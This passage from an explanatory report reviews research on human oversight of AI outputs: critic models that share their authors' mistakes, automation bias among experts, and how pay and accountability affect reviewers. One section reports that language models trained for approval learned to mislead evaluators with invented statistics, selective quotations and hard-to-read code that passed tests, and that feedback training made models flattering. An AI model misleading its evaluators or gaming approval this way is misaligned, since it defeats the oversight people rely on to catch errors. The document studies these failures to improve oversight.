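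Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models in a way that adjusts for their accuracy. Like kappa, their measure corrects for chance agreement, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine models judged answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

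Earlier research found that models favour their own outputs, a tendency called *self-preference*. Some leaderboards therefore exclude the judge's own answers from the ranking. Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough, because the judge also favours models that resemble it.

Self-preference can also have more than one cause. A judge might rate an answer highly because it is written in a familiar style, or because it contains a mistake the judge would also make. Rewriting the answer in a different style could reduce the effect of the familiar style, but not the effect of the shared mistake.

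Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. But both studies tested models judging alone, mostly on questions with fixed answers. They show that a critic is likely to share the author's mistakes, but they did not measure how many of those mistakes a human reviewer would catch.

### Answers trained to win approval

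Training can also make an AI author's mistakes harder for human reviewers to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to earn approval and then asked people to judge the models' answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it.

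The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either people's judgments of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers:

| What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
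|---|---|---|
| Arguments that people would judge correct | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers that chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the training had mainly made their wrong answers more convincing. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds compared with 540), so they weren't making less effort.

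The question-answering models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but could still pass all three to five human-written tests. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, not from this kind of training in general.

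These were small models, and the reviewers had little time and no critic to help them. Later work has found related problems. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, and cites research showing that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

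McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to write critiques that reviewers rated highly, which could reward a convincing complaint about a bug that isn't there. Deliberately inserting bugs into the code provided some protection, because the reviewers who rated critiques of that code knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

If a developer uses assisted grades to train the author, shared mistakes could also become more common. In the example with 1,000 answers, training would discourage the 50 mistakes that the related critic flags and the reviewer confirms, but reward the 50 that both pass. Over time, the author's remaining mistakes would increasingly be ones that the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues similarly worry that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones that make training worse.

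### Using a different critic or asking for evidence

Choosing a critic from a different model family than the author may help with shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, finding that a model trained on another's labels improved more if the two had made different mistakes before the training. But models from different companies can still share mistakes. The Google and Writer models did, and so did the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

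Whether AI reviewers catch a bug also depends on the type of bug. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found textbook bugs in five short programs every time. When bugs required specialised knowledge of the code's purpose, models from three families found them between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the subject and the family. One program used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five AI reviews of it objected to an assumption about sorting instead, and declared the program correct. A human reviewer who read any of them would have had a minor issue to investigate and false assurance that the rate calculation was right.

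A developer can test for shared mistakes directly by having experts find some of the chatbot's real mistakes without AI help, then counting how many of them each possible critic misses. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

The critic's instructions may also matter, because a critic that must always find fault will invent flaws in perfect answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the author, though its main purpose is to produce training rewards, not to help human reviewers. Letting the critic agree should reduce invented flaws, but a critic that shares the author's mistake will then endorse that mistake.

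Another response is to require the critic to give evidence that the reviewer can check. This helps when the critic invents a flaw, because the reviewer can open the painkiller's leaflet and see that the complaint is wrong. But when the critic misses a mistake, it makes no complaint and so gives no evidence. For the reviewer to catch those mistakes, the critic would also have to show evidence for the claims it marks as correct, as DeepMind's fact-checker did.

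Even then, the evidence has to be relevant and complete. The models Wen and colleagues trained could find real quotations to support wrong answers. Saunders and colleagues found that adding quotations to critiques saved people a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws.

For code, the reviewer can use a specification or tests that neither model wrote, but the tests have to be demanding. The programs that passed every test written by Wen's reviewers were still wrong, which the researchers knew because they had a larger set, averaging 34 tests per problem.

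## How reviewers' expertise changes the effect

Hiring reviewers who are harder to mislead is an obvious defence against a bad adviser, but reviewers can be experts in different ways. A pharmacist who has never graded a chatbot's answer has subject knowledge. A crowd worker who has checked a thousand answers has practice at the task, so he can look up a claim quickly and knows how the scoring guide treats a vague warning. A reviewer who has noticed that the adviser often overlooks drug interactions has knowledge of the adviser, even if she couldn't name an interaction herself.

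### How much advice an expert should take

An expert should usually take less advice than a novice. Suppose reviewers have no shared bias and the adviser's errors are independent of theirs. If a reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of *s* and the adviser's have a standard deviation of *d*, the most accurate weight on advice is:

best weight = s² / (s² + d²)

The table uses the earlier adviser, whose scores are typically off by 8 points:

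| | Error alone | Best weight on advice | Error at that weight | Error at a weight of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Expert | 5 | 0.28 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The expert gains a little from the advice if she moves about a quarter of the way toward it. If she moves as far as the novice should, she does worse than she would alone. So researchers have to look at an expert's accuracy to tell whether she is being stubborn when she mostly ignores advice.

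### Experts who use too little advice

Logg and colleagues did this with the national security professionals who used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did. The 70 professionals and 301 lay people answered four questions, saw advice, and answered again. They estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

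Lay people again favoured advice from the algorithm over advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but lay people were more accurate than the professionals when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. They also cite earlier research in which attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

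However, the test used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and a government imposed them two days before the deadline. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). The advice scored 0.08 for Tesla, 0.42 for Britain and 1.55 for the sanctions, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.50. With other questions, the professionals might have lost more accuracy by ignoring the advice, or none. The two groups also differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay people.

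Physicians can fail to benefit from advice that is much better than their own judgment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But physicians had to question the model themselves, so some may have asked poor questions rather than rejected good answers. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who were shown a customised model's opinion scored well above those who had only conventional resources.

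### Experts who follow advice anyway

Anchoring can also affect experts working in their own field. In a 1987 experiment, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents to tour a house and value it. The agents gave higher valuations when they had seen a higher listing price. Research has found similar anchoring in the sentences judges give.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested four policy experts on work closer to a reviewer's. The experts labelled the topics in interviews about India's AI policy, choosing from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. Their average agreement with GPT-4 was a kappa of 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. Three of the experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. (The researchers left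 out the fourth expert's speed because of interruptions.)

In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list of topics on their own, and the other two started from GPT-4's list. The first pair listed 27 topics. The second pair mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics instead of adding new ones, and ended up with 12. When all four met to agree on a final list, they included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews.

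Without an independent answer key, we can't rule out that the experts accepted some suggestions because they were good. That explanation fits the missing topics less well, because the experts themselves decided that these topics belonged on the list. The pair who started from GPT-4's list knew enough to judge a topic once someone raised it, but having that list gave them less reason to look for new ones.

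### Radiologists with different levels of experience

Few studies of people who grade AI outputs compare levels of expertise directly, but a study of radiologists provides a useful parallel. In the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 images looked. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

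| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right. A developer who tested reviewers only on items that the adviser had judged correctly would see little reason to pay more for experienced ones.

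These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they didn't compare them with readings made without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard for everyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how often readers called these scans unremarkable:

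| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why the most experienced readers resisted the false marks. Perhaps they were better at explaining why the AI might mark a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, though, which is too few to conclude that very experienced readers are immune to false marks.

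An adviser can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Reviewers can't apply their expertise to something they have barely looked at, whether it is a cancer on a mammogram or an unmarked part of a chatbot's answer that a pharmacist skims.

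Good advice can narrow the gap between novices and experts. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, AI help raised agreement among junior radiologists from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.61, and among senior ones from 0.54 to 0.61. Their accuracy also improved. On average, the chance that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 0.739 to 0.773. The reference labels came from biopsies and follow-up examinations, so the AI's advice couldn't have influenced them.

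A developer who checks only reviewers' ratings may miss some of the adviser's influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the right category for the image, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. Similarly, a reviewer might correctly give the painkiller answer a 4 but decide not to send it to a specialist because the adviser calls it low-risk.

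### Training people about AI

If subject knowledge isn't enough, a developer could teach reviewers about the weaknesses of AI advisers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

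| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by an average of 14 points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average score fell even though some physicians never looked at its advice.

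The 20 hours of training didn't make physicians in the trial safe from bad advice, but it may still have helped. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained ones would have done even worse. It also can't show whether the physicians shown the errors would have done better without ChatGPT, because every physician could consult it.

The training was also general. A physician might learn from it that language models sometimes invent facts, but not which of these cases ChatGPT would get wrong. The researchers had planted the errors, so even someone who knew ChatGPT's usual mistakes well couldn't have predicted where they would be. The trial tested physicians' alertness more than their knowledge of this adviser. A more useful course might show reviewers real mistakes, sorted by type, from the adviser they will use, and then test them on new examples.

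### Admissions officers who weren't swayed

The experts in these studies knew they were taking part in research. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on real decisions at a selective American university. During the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's prediction of how likely the university was to admit the applicant. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on different years of past decisions, and randomly chose which model's score to show for each of 19,545 applications.

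The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, most often to those in the middle of the range. Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be chance. If officers had anchored strongly on the score they saw, the difference would have been clearly larger. It also didn't grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

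The result rules out a strong effect, but not one large enough to matter to applicants. The confidence interval extends to an increase of about one percentage point. Officers admit only 4% of these applicants, so an extra point would increase admissions by a quarter.

Lee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the result. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have taken the scores seriously but ignored modest differences between them. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and officers had letters of recommendation that the models had not seen. The experiment included no inexperienced officers, so it can't show that expertise protected the experienced ones from the scores' influence. It also can't show that they were right to resist that influence, because nobody can say which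 applicants the university should have admitted.

A developer might still use the university's approach. Advice to look more closely at an answer would probably shift reviewers' scores less than a suggested score of 4.

### Reviewers who get better with practice

The third wave of experiments by Jain and colleagues shows how advice affects people with practice at the task. The reviewers were lay people from the same pool of crowd workers as before, not professional fact-checkers, but many had taken part in earlier waves or checked facts for other teams. Without help, they judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first wave.

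As reviewers improved, the advice worth showing them changed. On the 280 uncertain sentences, evidence no longer significantly helped practised reviewers. Alone, they were right 74.1% of the time, about as often as the second wave's reviewers had been with evidence. They may have learned to find for themselves the kind of passage the adviser had found for newer reviewers.

When practised reviewers saw everything the adviser produced, including its verdict and confidence score, their accuracy on these sentences fell to 70.0%. The adviser alone was right on only 60.5% of them, so following it could lower practised reviewers' accuracy more than newer reviewers'. Practised reviewers' accuracy would have fallen by about the same amount if they had copied the adviser's verdict on a random 30% of the sentences and used their own judgment on the rest. Without the confidence score, the fall was not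 statistically significant.

The effect on the whole set of sentences was small, because reviewers decided only the uncertain 15% and the routing rule used the adviser's own verdicts for the rest. When practised reviewers decided the uncertain sentences by majority vote, the rule was right 90.3% of the time if they worked alone, 90.5% if they saw the evidence and 88.9% if they saw everything.

Jain and colleagues didn't assign people at random to practise, so some of the improvement may have another cause. For example, the people who kept coming back may have been better at checking facts from the start. But the comparison between practised reviewers with and without advice doesn't depend on why they had improved. A display that helps reviewers in their first week could hinder them by their tenth, so a developer who tests advice on new reviewers should test it again later.

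### Whether better judges gain more from advice

If expertise helps people recognise bad advice, they should benefit most from an adviser when they are better at the task than it is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, supports this. It compares people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

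They illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In the table, the last two rows are estimates that assume the people and the AI made independent mistakes:

| | Classifying birds | Spotting fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 90% | 69% |
| When only one was right, people with AI chose correctly | 86% | 60% |
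| Always siding with the better party would have been correct | 61% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an algorithm. In the bird task, people seem to have been very good at telling which of their own answers to keep, but in the hotel review task, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

The results depended on whether participants were better than the AI at the particular task. The type of participant, such as doctors, students or crowd workers, made no significant difference. A pharmacist might therefore gain from an AI's advice on drug interactions, where she knows more than the AI, but not from its advice on whether a chatbot has quoted a legal case correctly.

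Some of the studies of people checking AI outputs don't fit the rule. Jain's practised reviewers were better than the adviser on the uncertain sentences, but seeing its full output made them worse. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study started less accurate than the AI agent but ended more accurate, so the way they received the advice may have mattered more than whether they or the AI were more accurate to begin with.

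Newer evidence also weakens the rule. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Both results resemble those of the 2024 analysis, but people gained a lot from AI only when it was better than they were. In the older experiments, the combination beat people by a wide margin when they were better than the AI.

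The later analysis also found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, even though they may be the least expert and so have the most to learn. But researchers also give crowd workers different tasks, often with less reason to care about the result, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons can't show what caused a difference.

In the later analysis, combinations also tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A developer could try this with the painkiller answer by having the adviser check the dosages against a drug database and asking the pharmacist whether the answer is safe for this particular user. She would then use her expertise on a question the adviser hadn't already answered.

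## How stakes, pay and accountability change the effect

A pharmacist who can catch the adviser's mistake still has to check for it. Most people in the experiments so far had little reason to check, since they earned a modest fee and nobody would suffer if they were wrong. Reviewers with more at stake might rely on advice less blindly.

"More at stake" could mean that a reviewer is paid more for being right, that she has to justify her grade to someone, or that a wrong grade could hurt a user. These can have different effects. A bonus for accuracy gives her a reason to check the model's advice. If she has to defend her grade to a manager, she may decide that agreeing with the advice is safest.

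### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is a choice people make when they judge that the benefit of checking the AI's output doesn't justify the effort. For example, people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

Suppose a reviewer can earn $12 an hour and gets a bonus of 50 cents for each correct grade. The adviser is right 88% of the time, and checking its verdict would raise her accuracy to 98%. The check is worth 5 cents to her (10% of 50 cents), which she could earn in 15 seconds. But looking up a drug interaction takes five minutes, or $1 of her time, so the bonus would have to be at least $10 per answer to make the check worthwhile. If the adviser were right 97% of the time, the bonus would have to be at least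 $100. The developer might do better to make checking faster than to raise the bonus.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 114 people to find the exits of difficult mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. Each person did some mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Participants followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often when the pay was higher.

Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, so they could spot where it went through a wall. This reduced over-reliance more than twice as much as the bonus did (2.47 against 0.93 on the statistical model's scale). In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, the AI gave its route as a long list of written directions ("left, left, up"), and people over-relied on it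 about as much as they did with no route.

These figures use the looser definition of over-reliance, which counts every acceptance of a wrong exit. Mazes also suit the researchers' theory well, because anyone who works at one long enough will find the exit and know it is right. A reviewer can spend an hour on a medical claim and still be unsure.

### A bonus for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues tested a bonus on a task of this harder kind by repeating three conditions of their fact-checking study with new reviewers. The reviewers would earn double their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Some worked alone, some saw only the adviser's evidence, and some saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts.

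On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided reviewers were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the bonus, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.4% for reviewers shown evidence alone, and also fell slightly with reasoning and verdicts. The bonus made reviewers slower by about the same amount regardless of how the advice was presented, so they seem to have tried harder without getting much better.

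With the bonus, unaided reviewers improved from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the adviser got wrong. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it makes some sense because these sentences were also harder for people. Reviewers who saw the adviser's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided reviewers with the same bonus. If anything, the gap was wider than without the bonus.

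The bonus also removed most of the reason to show reviewers the evidence. Among reviewers with the bonus, those who saw the evidence were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, but the difference was not significant. Jain and colleagues take this as a hint that their adviser may not help better reviewers much, and their later results with practised reviewers also suggested this.

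The way the bonus worked may explain why pay helped with mazes but not with fact-checking. The maze solvers earned more for each correct answer, but the fact-checkers had to reach a threshold. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of scoring at least 80% on six ratings, but only an 11% chance on 36. For many reviewers, the bonus may have depended more on luck than on whether they checked one more source. The maze solvers also worked at both rates of pay, which would have made the difference hard to ignore.

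Another possibility is that the model's verdicts mislead people who are already trying. A reviewer who reads a plausible argument for the wrong answer may search longer and find more support for that answer. More pay wouldn't help her unless it changed how she searched.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, hidden tests affected every specialist's pay, so the study can't show whether the incentive helped specialists use the AI agent's verdicts well.

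### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus made no clear difference in a much larger experiment, which varied the effort needed to correct the AI as well. Each of the 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports and said whether the figure above each one, given as the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, including errors like those language models had made on the same task.

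They varied three things at random:

- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- People who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

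The first three figures made no meaningful difference to what people did afterwards. This is surprising, because three wrong answers in a row would seem a good reason to distrust an adviser. Perhaps people judged each table on its own, or already had firm opinions about AI.

Having to enter the correct figure made people reject fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors, as expected if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for people's characteristics. If the AI had been right on nearly every table, discouraging corrections could have helped more, because there would have been few errors to miss and many correct figures to leave alone. But a developer who employs reviewers to catch rare, serious mistakes probably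 wouldn't want to discourage corrections.

The bonus had no consistent effect. It was also small. One person in ten would win it, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, less than 4% of the fee. The researchers acknowledge that people may have thought it too low or out of reach, but they also suggest that people were already doing their best. The results for different kinds of figures support this:

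| Figure shown | People who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with a digit misspelled | 82% |
| Wrong, taken from another year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong under the task's rules | 31% |
| Right, but only under a technical rule | 21% |

People could find a mistyped digit by looking carefully, but to find an error of the third kind they had to understand the rules for reporting emissions, which they couldn't learn from being offered a bonus. A developer with this problem would get more from a better tutorial or more expert reviewers than from a bonus.

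Participants' attitudes to AI, which they had reported a week earlier in what looked like an unrelated survey, were the best predictor of their performance. The more sceptical half were more accurate overall because they caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the final seven figures were wrong, so suspicion helped more often than it would with a good adviser.

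Only 1,230 participants took the survey. The others performed much like the people who viewed AI favourably, which suggests that a developer who hires reviewers in the usual way will get a fairly trusting group. Nobody assigned people their attitudes, so making reviewers more sceptical might not make them more accurate. Everyone in the experiment also saw the AI's figures, so it can't show how many errors people would have made without them.

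### A month's income for the right answer

A few pence may be too little to change how people think. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested the effect of a very large bonus. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems known to produce systematic errors, including an anchoring task. Students first worked on one kind of problem for no bonus, then on another for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a month's income for the typical student.

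Students took about 40% longer to answer with the larger bonus than with the smaller one, but they did significantly better on only one of the six tasks, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Even on that task, the improvement was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The larger bonus did not significantly reduce anchoring. Across all the tasks, between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong with the larger bonus.

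The results also surprised experts. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students trained in experimental economics to predict them. On average, they expected a small bonus to improve performance by 25% over no bonus, and a large bonus to improve it by another 25% over the small one.

The researchers suggest that money makes people rely less on their first intuition, which is enough to solve some problems. Other problems require a better way of thinking, which people don't find by spending more time on the wrong approach. Confidence was almost the same at every level of pay, so the students may have sensed that the extra effort wasn't helping.

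A reviewer who sees the adviser's 8 before grading the painkiller answer may not look for mistakes because the job pays too little, in which case a bonus may help. If she is anchored on the 8, she may spend longer on the answer and still adjust too little. Unlike the students, though, she can use the extra time to look up evidence independent of the 8. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pay won't remove anchoring than that it won't improve grading at all.

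### Having to justify a decision

Holding reviewers accountable costs a developer less than a month's income per reviewer. The researchers who first studied automation bias thought accountability might cure it. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, counts this experiment among the studies in which accountability improved performance.

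In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

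Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. Pilots who felt more accountable also checked their instruments more, but this link is harder to interpret because the researchers found it only when they looked back through the data. A strong sense of responsibility may lead pilots to check more, or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as more responsible. If the second explanation is right, a developer would gain more by hiring conscientious reviewers than by telling careless ones that they are accountable.

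Accountability can also increase reliance on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others would report the value on a business loan application, where a lender might question it. They then saw an estimate from either a valuation website or an estate agent and could revise their own. Some also read that 90% of the source's valuations were accurate.

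The table shows the weight on advice in the groups for which the paper reports it separately:

| Adviser and purpose | No accuracy figure | "90% accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, applying for a loan | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, applying for a loan | 0.58 | 0.79 |

People who saw no accuracy figure gave the algorithm considerably more weight when they had to report the value to a lender. A likely reason is that an algorithm's estimate looks objective and so is easier to defend. In a second experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues told 101 people to produce either an "objective" or an "accurate" valuation for a loan. Among those asked to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those asked to be accurate, though this difference was only marginally significant.

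The experiment can't show whether accountability made people's valuations better or worse. The advice was always 6% below a person's own first estimate, so people received different valuations of the same house, and the researchers didn't measure accuracy. The two purposes also differ in more than accountability, and people applying for the loan felt only slightly more pressure than the other group to justify their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale).

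Still, the result suggests why accountability might reduce automation bias in one setting and increase reliance in another. People prepare for the questions they expect. A reviewer who expects her manager to ask what she checked has a reason to open the painkiller's leaflet, while one who expects to be asked why she disagreed with the model has a reason not to disagree. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which auditors who knew their supervisor's view tended to produce evidence that fitted it. Reviewers could similarly guess that their employer trusts the adviser and look for evidence that supports its advice.

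A developer could easily create this problem by accident. Many tools let a reviewer accept a suggestion with one click but ask for a reason for rejecting it. This makes agreement easier than disagreement, as in the emissions experiment, even though the rule looks like a way to encourage careful thought. Asking for a short reason either way would remove the difference, but it would take more of the reviewer's time.

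Holding reviewers accountable for agreement would be worse. A bonus for agreement would have rewarded the two reviewers in the earlier example for copying an adviser that was less accurate than they were. Such a bonus is still tempting because the developer can calculate agreement without reference labels.

### When a wrong grade can hurt someone

Potential harm might make reviewers more careful, but it also changes how much they should rely on advice. Suppose passing a dangerous answer does 20 times as much harm as sending a safe one to a specialist. A reviewer should then send on any answer with more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being dangerous. If the adviser calls the painkiller answer safe, and 12% of the answers it calls safe are dangerous, she should send it on unless she finds further evidence that it is safe. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, she should accept the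 adviser's verdict. An ordinary accuracy bonus gives her no reason to treat the two mistakes differently, because it pays the same for avoiding either.

Very little evidence shows how reviewers behave when their mistakes have real consequences. Jain and colleagues told all their reviewers that false information from AI could lead people to make unsafe decisions, and some still over-relied on the adviser's verdicts. Since all the reviewers were told this, the study can't show whether it helped. The translators, crowd workers and programmers in the other grading experiments were mostly producing data for research. The medical experiments concern serious decisions, but the physicians and radiologists mainly judged written cases, stored images or simulated patients.

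The main exception is the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm's score had no detectable effect on admissions officers' decisions about real applicants. High stakes may have protected the officers from anchoring, but the experiment had no low-stakes group for comparison.

Planting wrong advice in a hospital could harm patients, so researchers have good reason not to do it. A developer could do it more safely by planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work and removing those items before anyone used the grades. Reviewers would know that some answers might be tests, but not which ones, so they would have to treat each answer as if it counted.

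### The EU's rule on automation bias

The European Union has addressed automation bias in law without waiting for such evidence. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

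The article concerns systems that can do serious harm, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It wouldn't normally cover a model that helps people grade chatbot answers during development.

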